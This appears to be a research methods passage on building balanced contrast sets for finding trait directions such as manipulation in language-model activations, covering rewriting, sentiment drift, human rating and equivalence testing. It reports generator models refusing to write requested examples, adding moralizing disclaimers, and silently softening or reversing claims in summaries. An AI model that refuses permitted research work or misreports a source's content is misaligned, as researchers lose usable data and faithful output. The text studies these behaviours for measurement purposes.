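2a + 2δc

The main effect of tone, b, cancels, but the interaction, c, does not. So if manipulation takes different forms in warm and cold texts, even a perfectly shared error in warmth distorts the trait direction.

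The closest published work on activations is *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which studied the internal representations of five reward models. They computed the difference between the representations of each rewritten reply and its original. For confidence and formatting, they used rewrites in both directions, and for verbosity and emojis, they subtracted the effect of a matched control rewrite. They also reserved one coordinate for changes that different kinds of rewrite have in common, and adjusted the sycophancy differences for such artifacts. *BiasReducer* doesn't use double rewriting or test the additivity that RATE needs. Like RATE, it can't remove coldness that appears only when the generator adds manipulation, because its coordinate covers only changes shared across kinds of rewrite.

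*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to study the scores that AI judges give. It divides the effect of an imperfect rewrite into the intended change, accidental changes to the property being judged, other by-products, and noise. It concludes that checks don't have to remove every error, as long as the errors stay small compared with the intended change. That standard is hard to meet here because valence affects activations so strongly.

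### When rewriting changes warmth

Suppose raters score warmth from 1 to 7, and the generator makes every rewrite 0.5 points warmer than it should be. Alternatively, suppose it makes a text 0.8 points colder when asked for manipulation and 0.2 points warmer when asked for honesty. The table gives the resulting warmth of the manipulative version minus that of the honest one, which should be zero:

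| Comparison | +0.5 in both directions | −0.8 for manipulation, +0.2 for honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest original and its rewrite | +0.5 | −0.8 |
| Manipulative original and its rewrite | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Rewrite and rewrite of the rewrite | 0 | −1.0 |

Double rewriting removes the shared error. When the error depends on direction, double rewriting leaves a gap of −0.8 − 0.2 = −1.0, larger than the gap from either single rewrite.

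The zero in the table also depends on a less obvious part of RATE's first assumption, that each rewrite's errors are drawn anew rather than added to those of the previous rewrite. Fixing typos meets this condition because the first rewrite leaves none for the second to fix. Warmth, however, might accumulate. If each rewrite adds 0.5 points of warmth, the first is 0.5 too warm and the second 1.0 too warm, which leaves a gap of 0.5. These gaps cancel if half of the families start from an honest text and half from a manipulative one.

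*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's method for sycophancy but always started from a plain reply, so an error that builds up with each rewrite would not cancel in its pairs. Its instructions also link tone to sycophancy. GPT-4o first made replies to 100 opinionated questions more agreeable, partly by validating the user's perspective, and then removed the agreeable language. An example of a sycophantic reply about exercise praises the user's "insightful question". Warmth is added and removed along with the sycophancy, so it remains in the difference between the two rewrites. This suits a study of sycophancy as it usually occurs, but a crossed set needs warmth and sycophancy to vary separately.

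A one-point gap can matter a good deal. If warm texts average 6 and cold ones 2, one point is a quarter of the difference between them. By the formulas given earlier, the estimated direction would then have a cosine of 0.89 with the true direction if valence has twice the effect of the trait, and 0.62 if it has five times.

The finished texts therefore still need a check for balance after double rewriting, preferably by human raters. If the manipulative versions turn out colder, the generator can rewrite their openings, but it should also give the honest versions an extra rewrite so that the repair doesn't create a new difference between the two sides.

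## How the generating model lets valence back in

Double rewriting cancels errors that a generator makes in both directions of editing. It doesn't cancel errors that fall mostly on one cell, which training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to produce. The model may make manipulative messages hostile, drop the lie that made them manipulative, or not write them at all. It can also change a text's sentiment when it is told to change something else.

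### Manipulation that turns into shouting

A model asked to play a schemer may write a bully instead. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how faithfully language models play fictional characters in *Too Good to be Bad*. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, contains 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave each model a character's profile and a scene, and told it to perform as an expert actor. Language models then scored each performance, deducting points wherever it contradicted the character's traits. Average fidelity fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

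Most of that decline occurs between the flawed characters and the egoists, whom the benchmark defines as self-serving and manipulative but not necessarily malicious. That definition fits most of the manipulators in a contrast set, including the Ruth who invents a deadline.

In one scene, a cunning queen named Maeve tries to talk her way into the tower of Erawan, a suspicious king. Claude Opus 4.1 had Maeve insult the king, who flew into a rage, shoved her and threatened her. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, had the two probe each other with smiles and veiled provocations. Claude's version lost 16 points, compared with 8 for GLM's. In a contrast set, Claude's version would put shouting into the manipulative cell, and the resulting direction would partly represent hostility.

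The scores are better evidence for the general decline than for this explanation of it. Among villains, the average penalty was 3.39 for manipulative characters, 3.33 for cruel ones and 3.74 for loyal ones, so manipulation was not unusually hard to portray. The claim that models replace scheming with aggression comes from reading their outputs, and Maeve's scene is the main example.

The models in that study date from 2025. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, using 211 characters. In scenes with three characters, scores were 5.9 to 9.2 points lower when at least two were immoral. The highest average was 44.8, for DeepSeek-V3.2 with mostly moral characters. Human evaluators saw the same trend.

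Jun and colleagues also found that models still conveyed surface personality, such as extraversion, but did much worse on goals and moral values. In OLMo-3.1-32B, preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers, cut fidelity to immoral characters from 13.4 to 7.0 but barely changed fidelity to moral ones. This is a problem for a contrast set because manipulation depends on what the speaker is trying to achieve, and a generator could reproduce a manipulator's cold manner but leave out the scheme.

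Neither study measured warmth or included the strongest models of late 2026, so researchers need to examine their own generator's texts. For the lease family, they can count the insults, threats and orders in the manipulative messages and in the honest messages of the same tone, then compare the totals.

Asking for a behavior can change the tone even when the behavior isn't immoral. Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2026), in *Breaking the Assistant Mold*, had GPT-4o create characters for ten fictional and realistic settings. With ordinary methods, the characters nearly always answered questions directly, and their answers were uniformly positive. When the researchers gave characters other ways of responding, such as refusing or deflecting, the answers also became more varied in sentiment, length and punctuation. In a crossed set, that change in sentiment would be valence leakage.

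### Malice that goes missing

Models can also make people's motives too kind. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), a doctor discovers that another doctor is committing insurance fraud by charging for treatment that no patient received. In some endings the doctor says nothing, and in others the doctor tells the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Gemma 4 12B, an open model, simulated 200 respondents for each ending, rating possible motives from 1 to 6. Its ratings of the doctor's wish to harm others were 0.47 to 0.97 points below those of two human samples (125 and 742 people). When the doctor reported the fraud, its ratings of concern for others were 0.87 to 1.16 points above the human ratings. Four Claude models from 2026 showed the same tendencies.

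The gap was larger in free text. For a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on the ending. At most 1% of Gemma's completions did. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%. With a control sentence about moving an armchair, it was 0% to 7%.

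A generator may therefore fail to write a malicious speaker unless the speaker has an explicit motive, which is another reason to state one in the shared scene. A self-interested motive, such as Ruth's need to stay near work, is usually better than a grudge, which would make the honest, warm version hard to believe.

Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma represented malice internally but left it out of its answers. They trained probes on 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the sentence stating why the person acted. For self-interest and intent to harm, the probe readings and the ratings did not differ reliably, so the low ratings probably reflected a weak internal signal. For duty and concern for others, the ratings exceeded the probe readings. A model under study may also read a polite manipulator too charitably, even when the text is what the researchers wanted.

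Wu and Shi's 70 events resemble a minimal-pair set, and three volunteers identified the intended motive in 98% of judgments. But the events are not balanced for valence, since a sentence about wanting to harm someone is nastier than one about duty. When Wu and Shi steered Gemma toward either malevolent motive, its ratings of both rose, and they concluded that steering worked "by valence rather than by motive". Their other results fit that conclusion poorly, because a shift in valence should move ratings of good and bad motives in opposite directions. The same steering also raised ratings of concern for others, and steering away from either benevolent motive lowered ratings of both malevolent ones. A general change in willingness to agree with statements would explain these results better.

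A generator may also correct a lie that its instructions require. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 22 versions of language models summarize 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in a central claim, which agreed with the models' beliefs in one and contradicted them in the other. Summaries of the contradicting documents were less faithful by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some softened "confirmed" to "claims", some added words like "debunked", and some reported the opposite of the source without warning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened the gap in several larger models, including from 26.1 to 40.7 points in Llama 3.1 70B.

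In the lease family, silent correction would change "tonight" back to "by the 30th" and leave an honest message in a manipulative cell. If this happened to half of the warm manipulative messages and none of the cold ones, the trait contrast would shrink from 2a to 1.5a − 0.5c, which leans toward the cold form of manipulation. Correction may be much rarer here than in summaries, because Ruth's deadline contradicts a made-up scene rather than a fact about the world. Checking each deadline against the scene will catch the corrected lies, and counting hedges such as "I think" and "apparently" in each cell will reveal the softened ones.

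### Rewriting shifts sentiment by itself

Sentiment can change even when a model is told to edit as little as possible. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars and counted emotional words using a standard word list. The models increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%. When people revised the same essays, most emotion categories changed by less than 5%. The shift varied by model, and Claude Haiku's was smaller when it had an expert's feedback on the essay.

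Some edits also changed the argument. One student wrote that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks didn't outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits.

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) found a drift toward neutral instead. They asked older open models to improve arguments, including some essays from the same collection, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. For a version of Llama 3.1 70B, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to +1 fell from 0.13 to 0.11. Nearly half the texts became clearly more negative and about a quarter clearly more positive. English texts generally became more negative, while short German ones became more positive.

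The two studies measured different things. A text can gain both positive and negative words without much change in its overall sentiment. But the positive words increased more, which would normally raise the overall score, so differences in the models and instructions probably explain some of the disagreement. The drop Huber and Niklaus found is also very small, and because the original texts were mildly positive on average, a drift toward neutral is hard to tell from a drift toward negative.

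Two other studies are consistent with a drift toward blandness. *What's Taboo for You?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini made sentences less sensitive when asked to paraphrase them. Experts' sensitivity ratings fell most for taboo sentences, by 1.7 on the study's scale. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) found that after models are trained as assistants, their fiction has less conflict and surprise, and more neutral emotion.

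The effect of a generator's drift on a crossed set depends on the kind of drift. Suppose the drift affects only the manipulative texts, and that warm texts start at +1 and cold ones at −1. If rewriting moves them a fifth of the way toward zero, they end at +0.8 and −0.8. Their average is still zero, so tone still cancels from the trait contrast. If rewriting instead makes both kinds warmer by 0.2, the average rises to 0.2 and the contrast gains 0.2b. Drift toward neutral causes a similar problem in a flattery set with only warm and neutral versions, because the warm texts cool and the neutral ones don't change to offset the cooling.

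Researchers can't predict from published averages which of these their generator will do, because the drift varies with the model, the instructions and even the language. They can measure the drift by giving the generator finished texts from all four cells and asking it to reword them lightly without changing tone or content. Subtracting the change in sentiment for the honest texts from the change for the manipulative ones gives the part of the drift that can confound the trait direction.

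### Refusals, disclaimers and good defaults

When the generating model refuses some requests, the cell loses texts, probably not at random. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) describes a project that used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite toxic texts without the toxicity. The researchers chose this model partly because it refused less often than GPT-4o, but some texts still repeatedly triggered safety responses, and the researchers removed them from the collection. If the harshest texts trigger the most refusals, the remaining texts will be milder than intended.

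A model's refusal to write examples can leave a whole cell empty. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to build directions for 53 traits in two open models, using each model's own replies. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any examples of "evil" when that word appeared in its instructions. Such refusals affected only 6 of 106 combinations of trait and model, but they are another reason to describe the edit without naming the trait.

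Even a generator that never refuses doesn't write neutral text by default. Seventeen of the traits in the audit were ways a clinician might behave with a patient. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged seven of them desirable and ten undesirable. Without steering, both models strongly showed six of the desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and none of the undesirable ones. The only mismatch was the seventh desirable trait, an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation.

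A set that compares instructed bad behavior with a model's ordinary replies therefore also compares bad practice with good practice. To avoid this, the texts without the trait need instructions as specific as those for the texts with it. However, the evidence comes from one psychologist and two fairly small models. Desirability is also not the same as warmth, since excessive validation, one of the clinician traits, is undesirable but probably warm.

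A generator might write the requested text but add a disclaimer or moralizing ending that marks it as bad. For example, it might write Ruth's false deadline and then add that honesty matters between flatmates. Suppose such an ending moves a text's activation by w and appears in a share f of the manipulative texts but in none of the honest ones. The trait contrast becomes 2a + f·w. If w is five times as long as 2a, endings on a tenth of the manipulative texts add a component half as long as the trait effect. These endings distort the contrast most when researchers read activations at the last token. In the lease family, a script can find anything added after the closing question.

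### Checks that need no human raters

Before asking people, or another language model, to rate warmth, researchers can look for leakage in the texts themselves. The easiest check is to run a sentiment classifier on every message and average its scores by cell. With invented scores from −1 to +1, the result might be:

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Honest | 0.60 | −0.10 |

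The manipulative texts have an average valence of 0.05 and the honest ones 0.25. This gap of 0.20 is a quarter of the 0.80 difference between warm and cold texts, which is enough to distort the trait direction where valence is strong. Most of the gap comes from the cold texts, where manipulation may have turned into aggression.

But sentiment scores reflect both a message's tone and the events it describes, so the bad news in Ruth's false deadline may lower the score of a friendly message. Scoring the messages again without the sentence that gives the reason will show how much of the gap comes from that sentence, though neither score will detect sarcasm.

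A classifier trained on the set itself can detect differences that a general sentiment tool misses. Researchers train it to distinguish warm from cold using only honest messages, then apply it to families it hasn't seen and test whether its warmth score predicts manipulation. They test warm and cold messages separately, because an AUC of 0.7 in one tone and 0.3 in the other could average out to 0.5. The AUC should be close to 0.5 in each. If tone is always set in the opening clause, the classifier may learn only those openings and miss a cold phrase later in the message. Training a second classifier on warm and cold messages from another source helps detect such phrases.

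Word lists show what is causing a difference. For each word, researchers count the families in which it appears in the manipulative message but not in the honest one of the same tone, then subtract the number of families where the reverse is true. "Tonight" should rank high because it is part of the lie. "Fine", "obviously" or "sorry" would suggest that the tone differs too. The list should include pronouns, which many text tools discard. Even when Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models removed 31% to 56% of pronouns. A message with fewer uses of "I" and "you" can sound distant. Researchers can estimate how large a difference chance would produce by randomly swapping the trait labels within families and recounting many times. A word list misses anything that depends on word order or context, and it works poorly when each family expresses coldness in different words.

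Rejection counts for each cell show refusals and failed edits, but they miss texts that were softened and still passed the filter. In the summarizing study, on documents that contradicted the models' beliefs about safety or social topics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim 1.3% of the time. A preference-trained version of Tulu 3 70B silently reversed it 46.9% of the time. Claude would look like the worse generator if only refusals were counted, but Tulu's reversed texts would do more damage to a set because they look usable.

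Researchers can also have two generators write the same families and compare the sentiment gaps. If the gaps differ, at least one generator is adding valence to the trait contrast. Mixing their texts is less informative. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) alternated between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo when writing 50 contrast pairs, to avoid the quirks of a single model. Alternating dilutes a quirk that only one model has, but it doesn't reduce a bias they share. Shared biases are likely, since all three models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested moved the essays in much the same direction. Similar gaps from two generators are therefore only weak evidence that a set is balanced, especially if both models had similar training.

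## Checking with human raters that valence is balanced

Sentiment classifiers and word lists catch some valence leakage, but they can't measure how a message sounds to someone reading it in context, so people have to rate the messages. For a set that crosses manipulation with tone, the ratings are used to check the tone gap, which is the average warmth of the manipulative messages minus that of the honest ones. It should be close to zero.

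### Questions and raters

Each property needs its own question. A single question such as "How positive is this message?" would mix Ruth's tone with her lie and with the news about the lease. For the lease family, the questions might be:

| Property | Question | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | How warm or cold does the wording of Ruth's message sound? Judge only how it sounds, not whether she should have sent it. | −3 (very cold) to +3 (very warm) |
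| Trait | Is Ruth trying to influence Owen in a way that would fail if he understood what she was doing? | 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely) |
| Moral approval | How right or wrong is it for Ruth to send this message? | −3 (very wrong) to +3 (very right) |

The trait question follows the definition in the specification and avoids the word "manipulative", which invites moral judgment. Ratings on this question should differ clearly between the manipulative and honest versions, and by about the same amount in both tones. The approval question measures the moral difference that remains in the set after tone is crossed with the trait.

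Raters shouldn't know what the study is testing. Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology interns who didn't know the hypothesis rate questionnaire items. The interns practiced on 20 training items, then scored each property on its own seven-point scale with labeled points.

Raters also shouldn't see two versions of the same scenario. Someone who reads both the warm and the cold Ruth will work out what differs and may exaggerate it. With 40 families, researchers can divide the 160 messages into four lists of 40, each with one version of every family and ten messages from each cell. Ten people rating each list, or 40 raters per question, gives every message ten ratings. A rater who finds everything cold then lowers all four cells equally.

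For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) recruited 151 raters through Prolific, a website for research participants, to judge replies written by AI models. The raters first did two practice items with feedback. Contreras also randomly reversed the wording of the statements to offset any habit of agreeing. A tone study can similarly swap the ends of the scale for half of the raters. It should also include a few messages with obvious answers, such as an open insult, and set a rule in advance for excluding raters who get them wrong.

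Careless raters make a set look more balanced than it is. If a third of raters answer at random, with an average of zero, a true tone gap of −0.42 will appear as −0.28. But they will also shrink a 3-point difference between warm and cold messages to 2 points, so the gap stays at 14% of that difference. The gap is therefore safer to judge as a share of the warm–cold difference than in points.

Researchers should report reliability for each question separately, because an average can hide a question on which raters barely agree. Plisiecki and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.781 for valence and 0.726 for social desirability, but only 0.098 for how far an item depended on the human world.

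Even reasonable questions can produce noisy answers. In Contreras's study, agreement about individual replies was only 0.18 to 0.43, depending on the statement. More raters help. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the average of k ratings has reliability

kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, three raters give 0.56, ten give 0.81 and twenty give 0.90.

### When a bad act makes the wording seem colder

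The halo effect happens when an overall impression influences ratings of separate properties. A rater who knows that Ruth invented the deadline may dislike her, and so rate "I've really loved living with you" as less warm than the same words in the version where Ruth is honest. The tone ratings then differ even though the openings are identical.

Fixing a gap like this can damage the set. If the generator makes the wording of the manipulative messages warmer until raters score them equal to the honest ones, that wording will be warmer than the wording of the honest messages. The trait direction would then lean toward warmth instead of coldness.

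The usual remedy is to give each question to a different group of raters, so that nobody has to decide whether Ruth is doing wrong before judging how she sounds. The closest evidence comes from *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), which studied language models that grade exam essays on five criteria. It measured halo as the correlation that remained between a model's scores on different criteria after adjusting statistically for essay quality. Scoring each criterion in a separate call lowered the median halo of six low-cost models from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell in five of them. Trained human graders also show halo, but its estimated size depends heavily on the calculation. For the same graders, Sunkavalli got 0 to 0.26 when modeling them alone and 0.36 to 0.59 when modeling them together with the AI judges.

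Using separate groups of raters doesn't remove the effect completely, because people who answer only the tone question may still notice the lie and disapprove. In the study by Ayesh and colleagues, ratings of trust and sociability overlapped even though they came from mostly different raters.

The tone raters can also be split into two groups. One group reads only the message, so they can't know that Ruth is lying, and the other reads the scene as well. If the gap is −0.05 without the scene and −0.45 with it, the wording is close to balanced, and most of the difference comes from how people react to the lie. The model under study also reads the scene and may represent the message in a similar way, but this would be a difference in moral judgment, which the set isn't meant to balance.

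Researchers still need the group that sees the scene, because context can turn warm words into sarcasm. After the tone ratings, they can ask this group whether Ruth means what she says, and rewrite any honest-version messages that people find insincere. With two tone groups, a trait group and an approval group, 40 families require 160 raters.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show balance

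Many researchers check their materials by testing whether two sets differ significantly, and treat p > 0.05 as proof that they match. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, examined articles published in *Brain & Language* from 2011 to 2013. Of 86 that reported known properties of their materials or participants, 58 included significance tests on those properties. In 47 of those, the researchers took a non-significant result to mean that the groups were matched.

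Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains that a non-significant result means only that the data would not be surprising if the true difference were zero. In a small study, the same data would also be unsurprising under many other differences. In an equivalence test, researchers choose a margin and assume the true difference is at least that large until the data rule it out. Lakens describes a procedure with two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, both of which must be significant. With a 5% error rate for each test, this is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely inside the margin.

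For the tone gap, researchers first calculate one number per family, the average warmth of its two manipulative versions minus that of its two honest versions. Suppose that 40 families have an average gap of −0.12 points with a standard deviation of 0.60, and that the margin is 0.30. The standard error is 0.60/√40 = 0.0949, and the two test statistics are

(−0.12 + 0.30)/0.0949 = 1.90

(−0.12 − 0.30)/0.0949 = −4.43

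The first has to be above 1.68 and the second below −1.68, so the set passes. The next table adds sets of other sizes with the same average and standard deviation:

| Families | 90% interval for the tone gap | Equivalence test, margin 0.30 | Ordinary test of a zero gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.43 to 0.19 | Fails | p = 0.50 |
| 40 | −0.28 to 0.04 | Passes | p = 0.21 |
| 100 | −0.22 to −0.02 | Passes | p = 0.048 |

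Researchers who relied on the ordinary test would accept the set of 12, which has the weakest evidence for balance, and reject the set of 100, which has the strongest. The results in the last row are consistent because, as Lakens points out, a difference can be reliably different from zero and still too small to matter.

If a set fails with only 12 families, there are too few data to tell whether it is balanced. By Lakens's sample-size formula, about 35 families give an 80% chance of passing if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is −0.12, a set of 40 families will pass a little under 60% of the time, and a set of 100 about 90%.

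The average can also hide two opposite gaps. If manipulative messages are rated 0.5 points warmer than honest ones in the warm cells and 0.5 points colder in the cold cells, the overall gap is zero and tone cancels out of the main effect of manipulation. Tone doesn't cancel out of the simple effects, which are the effects of manipulation within each tone, so researchers who plan to use those should also test the gap in the warm and cold cells separately.

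### Choosing the margin

Any set can pass if the margin is wide enough. In *An item sorting heuristic to derive equivalent parallel test versions*, four versions of a test passed as equivalent in response time with a margin of 0.6 standard deviations. This shows only that no two versions differed by more than a medium-sized effect. Setting the margin in standard deviations is also a problem for ratings, because noisier raters increase the standard deviation, which widens the margin in rating points.

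Medicine offers a better basis for setting the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of lower back pain, where 9 millimeters on a 100-millimeter scale is the difference at which patients say they feel slightly better rather than the same. The equivalent for tone would be the smallest difference in warmth that readers notice. But a language model may respond to differences that readers overlook, so it makes more sense to set the margin by how much a difference in warmth of that size would change the direction.

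If warm and cold messages are 3 points apart on average, a gap of 0.30 is a tenth of that difference, so s = 0.1. In the earlier example, the tone effect was twice as long as the trait effect, so r = 2. With these values, the cell-mean model gives a cosine of about 0.04 between the estimated directions for two unrelated traits, and a cosine of 0.98 between each estimated direction and its true direction. Both figures are good enough for most purposes.

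At a layer where tone has five times the effect of the trait, the same gap gives 0.20 and 0.89. Keeping the spurious cosine at 0.04 would require a margin of 0.12 points. With the same standard deviation, researchers would then need about 215 families for an 80% chance of passing, even if the true gap were zero. Estimating r from a pilot set is therefore worthwhile before deciding how many families to write. If careless raters or weak edits leave the warm and cold messages only 2 points apart, a margin of a tenth of that difference shrinks from 0.30 points to 0.20.

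### Families are a sample too

The raters are a sample of the people who might read the messages, and the families are a sample of the scenarios someone might have written. Herbert Clark argued in 1973 that psychologists who studied language were ignoring the second kind of sampling. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, he summarizes the problem by saying that treating participants but not items as sampled leads to claims that are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Individual items always differ a little, so with enough participants almost any two lists of words will differ significantly.

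*Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects* (Chang and Lane, 2016) uses invented data to show that matching items doesn't solve this. Three people rate ice cream and three others rate cake, in the same three flavors. In both versions of the data, ice cream averages 6.67 and cake averages 4. In the first version, ice cream is ahead by 1.67 to 3.33 points in every flavor. In the second, it is behind by 1.33 in one flavor and ahead by 3.00 and 6.33 in the other two. An analysis of each person's average gives p = 0.001 for both versions. When the analysis also treats the flavors as sampled, p is 0.019 for the first version and 0.180 for the second. Item families match scenarios as this example matches flavors, but the tone gap can still vary between scenarios.

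This limits how much extra raters can help. Suppose single ratings of a message have a standard deviation of 1.2 around its true warmth. With ten ratings per message, this noise contributes 0.38 to the standard deviation of the family gaps. If the total is 0.60, real differences between families account for about 0.46. Even with unlimited raters, 12 families would have an interval of −0.36 to 0.12 and would still fail.

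Testing one gap per family, as in the example above, takes account of the sampling of families but not of raters, who may differ in how strongly they react to manipulation. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating Stimuli as a Random Factor in Social Psychology*, recommend mixed models, which handle both at once. For tone ratings, a simple version without the interaction is

rating = average + ½t × (tone gap + family's departure + rater's departure) + ½v × (warm–cold difference) + family + rater + noise

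where t and v are +1 or −1 as before. The two departures let the gap vary across families and across raters, and the interval for the average tone gap then reflects both.

Sassenhagen and Alday reasonably object to testing materials at all, because researchers want to know about the items they used, not a larger population of items. For word length, which a script can count exactly, they recommend reporting the difference and including length in the final analysis. Tone is different because ratings contain error. Families are also a sample if people rate only 40 of the 100 in a set, or if the researchers claim that their method will produce balanced texts on new subjects. If people rate every family and the researchers make no wider claim, only rater error matters, and the interval will be narrower.

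### A design that failed its check

Category labels are a poor guarantee of balance, as Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*, found with photographs. Zhou wanted a fear direction for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, to test whether steering would make it readier to call earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. Fear photographs were meant to be unpleasant and highly arousing, and sadness photographs unpleasant but less arousing. The source collection already included people's ratings of valence, from −3 to +3, and of arousal, from 0 to 6. For the 1,766 photographs that Zhou kept, the averages were:

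| Class | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | −1.82 | 3.41 |
| Sadness | −2.16 | 3.75 |
| Happiness | +2.30 | 3.18 |
| Neutral | 0.00 | 0.81 |

Fear was 0.20 standard deviations less arousing than sadness, and also less negative. Zhou concluded that the set could not support any claim that arousal explains a difference between fear and sadness.

The failure affects how the main result can be interpreted. With the fear direction added, the model flagged 75.7% of unsafe buildings, up from 27.0%, while a matched happiness direction had no significant effect. Arousal alone is an unlikely explanation, since the happiness photographs were nearly as arousing as the fear ones. Negative valence is harder to rule out because Zhou found no usable strength at which to steer with a sadness direction, which would have been the natural comparison.

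An earlier filter may have contributed to the problem. Zhou had removed photographs of disasters and damaged buildings so that the direction would not just detect rubble. This removed 45% of the fear photographs and 41% of the sadness ones, but only 17% of the neutral and 7% of the happy ones. If the discarded fear photographs were the most frightening, the filter lowered the arousal of the fear class.

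### Rewriting, dropping and matching

A set that fails the balance check can often be repaired. When a few families cause most of the gap in ratings, rewriting them is usually best because it keeps their subjects in the set, though dropping them is quicker. Another option is matching, which means choosing texts from a larger pool so that their ratings balance.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built a personality questionnaire for language models from pairs of statements about different traits. They matched the statements in each pair on desirability so that a model could not look good just by choosing the nicer one. An optimization program selected the pairs from 98 statements. It first minimized the largest desirability gap within any pair and then the total squared mismatch, while keeping the five traits equally represented.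 The resulting 30 pairs had an average gap of 0.03 and a largest gap of 0.18 on a scale from 1 to 9. The worst-matched pair was "Believe that others have good intentions" (7.43) and "Can say things beautifully" (7.62).

The questionnaire made it much harder for models to inflate their scores. When Okada and colleagues told nine models to make a good impression, scores on ordinary rating scales improved significantly in all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only four of 45 on the matched pairs. But the pairs also replaced separate ratings with comparisons, so we can't attribute the whole difference to matching. The matched version was also somewhat worse at recovering the personalities the researchers had assigned to the models.

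Messages from different families can't be paired like this because they wouldn't be minimal pairs. Researchers can instead have the generator write three candidates for each cell of a family, which gives 81 combinations of four messages. A similar program can then pick one combination per family to keep the tone gaps small and the lengths close. This requires rating three times as many messages.

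Dropping and matching both select on noisy ratings, which makes the set look more balanced than it is. Suppose 100 families have an average tone gap of −0.40 and half of the variation in their measured gaps is rating error. If researchers drop the worst families until the measured average is zero, the true average will be about −0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.20, because some of the remaining families only seemed balanced to the raters they happened to get. Sunkavalli avoided a similar bias by sorting essays by one grader's scores and measuring them with another's. For a contrast set, researchers should use one group's ratings to choose the texts and a new group's ratings to decide whether the finished set passes. New raters should also score any rewritten messages.

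Selection can also weaken the trait. The families with the smallest tone gaps may be those with the mildest lies, so a set could become balanced by becoming less manipulative. Researchers should compare trait ratings and subjects before and after a repair, and report how many families they dropped.

### Whether language models can replace the raters

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than people, rated the desirability of the statements in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire. Each model rated every statement 30 times, which left almost no random error, but repetition doesn't remove a bias that the models share. As a check, both models also rated 100 adjectives that have published human ratings, and each model's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.95. This is strong evidence that models can estimate how desirable people find single trait words, but weaker evidence that they can do so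 for messages, whose warmth depends on the whole text and on the scene.

A model's scores can also correlate highly with human scores and still have the bias that matters here. For example, a model might rate tone just as people do, except that it scores every manipulative message 0.5 points too cold. If warm and cold messages are 3 points apart, its scores for the four cells will correlate with human scores at 0.99. But its scores will show a gap of −0.5 between manipulative and non-manipulative messages in a balanced set, and no gap in a set whose manipulative messages are 0.5 points too warm.

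In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve models graded 977 Brazilian exam essays. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, so correlation is a poor guide to average scores. General harshness isn't a serious problem for a contrast set because it cancels if the same model rates every cell, but halo doesn't cancel. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models had more halo than trained graders, but a later comparison on the same essays and criteria found no credible excess, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Switching to a newer version of a model moved the average score by as much as 133 points, so one fixed version should rate the whole set.

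Models may also agree with each other for reasons that people don't share. Contreras had 25 models describe their own behavior, then had people and three model judges rate samples of that behavior. Human and model ratings correlated at 0.51 on average. For responsiveness, which includes adapting to and engaging with users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was barely significant in a single test (p = 0.04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. Similarly, a generator and a model judge could both treat wording as friendly when human readers find it stiff or false.

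Language models are therefore useful for screening drafts, but people should decide whether the finished set passes. If the budget covers human ratings for only 40 of 100 families, a model can rate all 100, and researchers can compare its tone gap with the human one on the 40 that both rated. Suppose the gap on those 40 is −0.35 in the model's ratings and −0.12 in the human ratings. The model's bias is about −0.23, so a model gap of −0.30 on the other 60 families corresponds to a human gap of about −0.07. The final interval has to include the uncertainty in this correction. The correction also does little to make ratings of individual texts more accurate. When Sunkavalli adjusted the essay graders' average scores using 100 essays that people had graded, the graders' typical error fell only from 191 points to 160.

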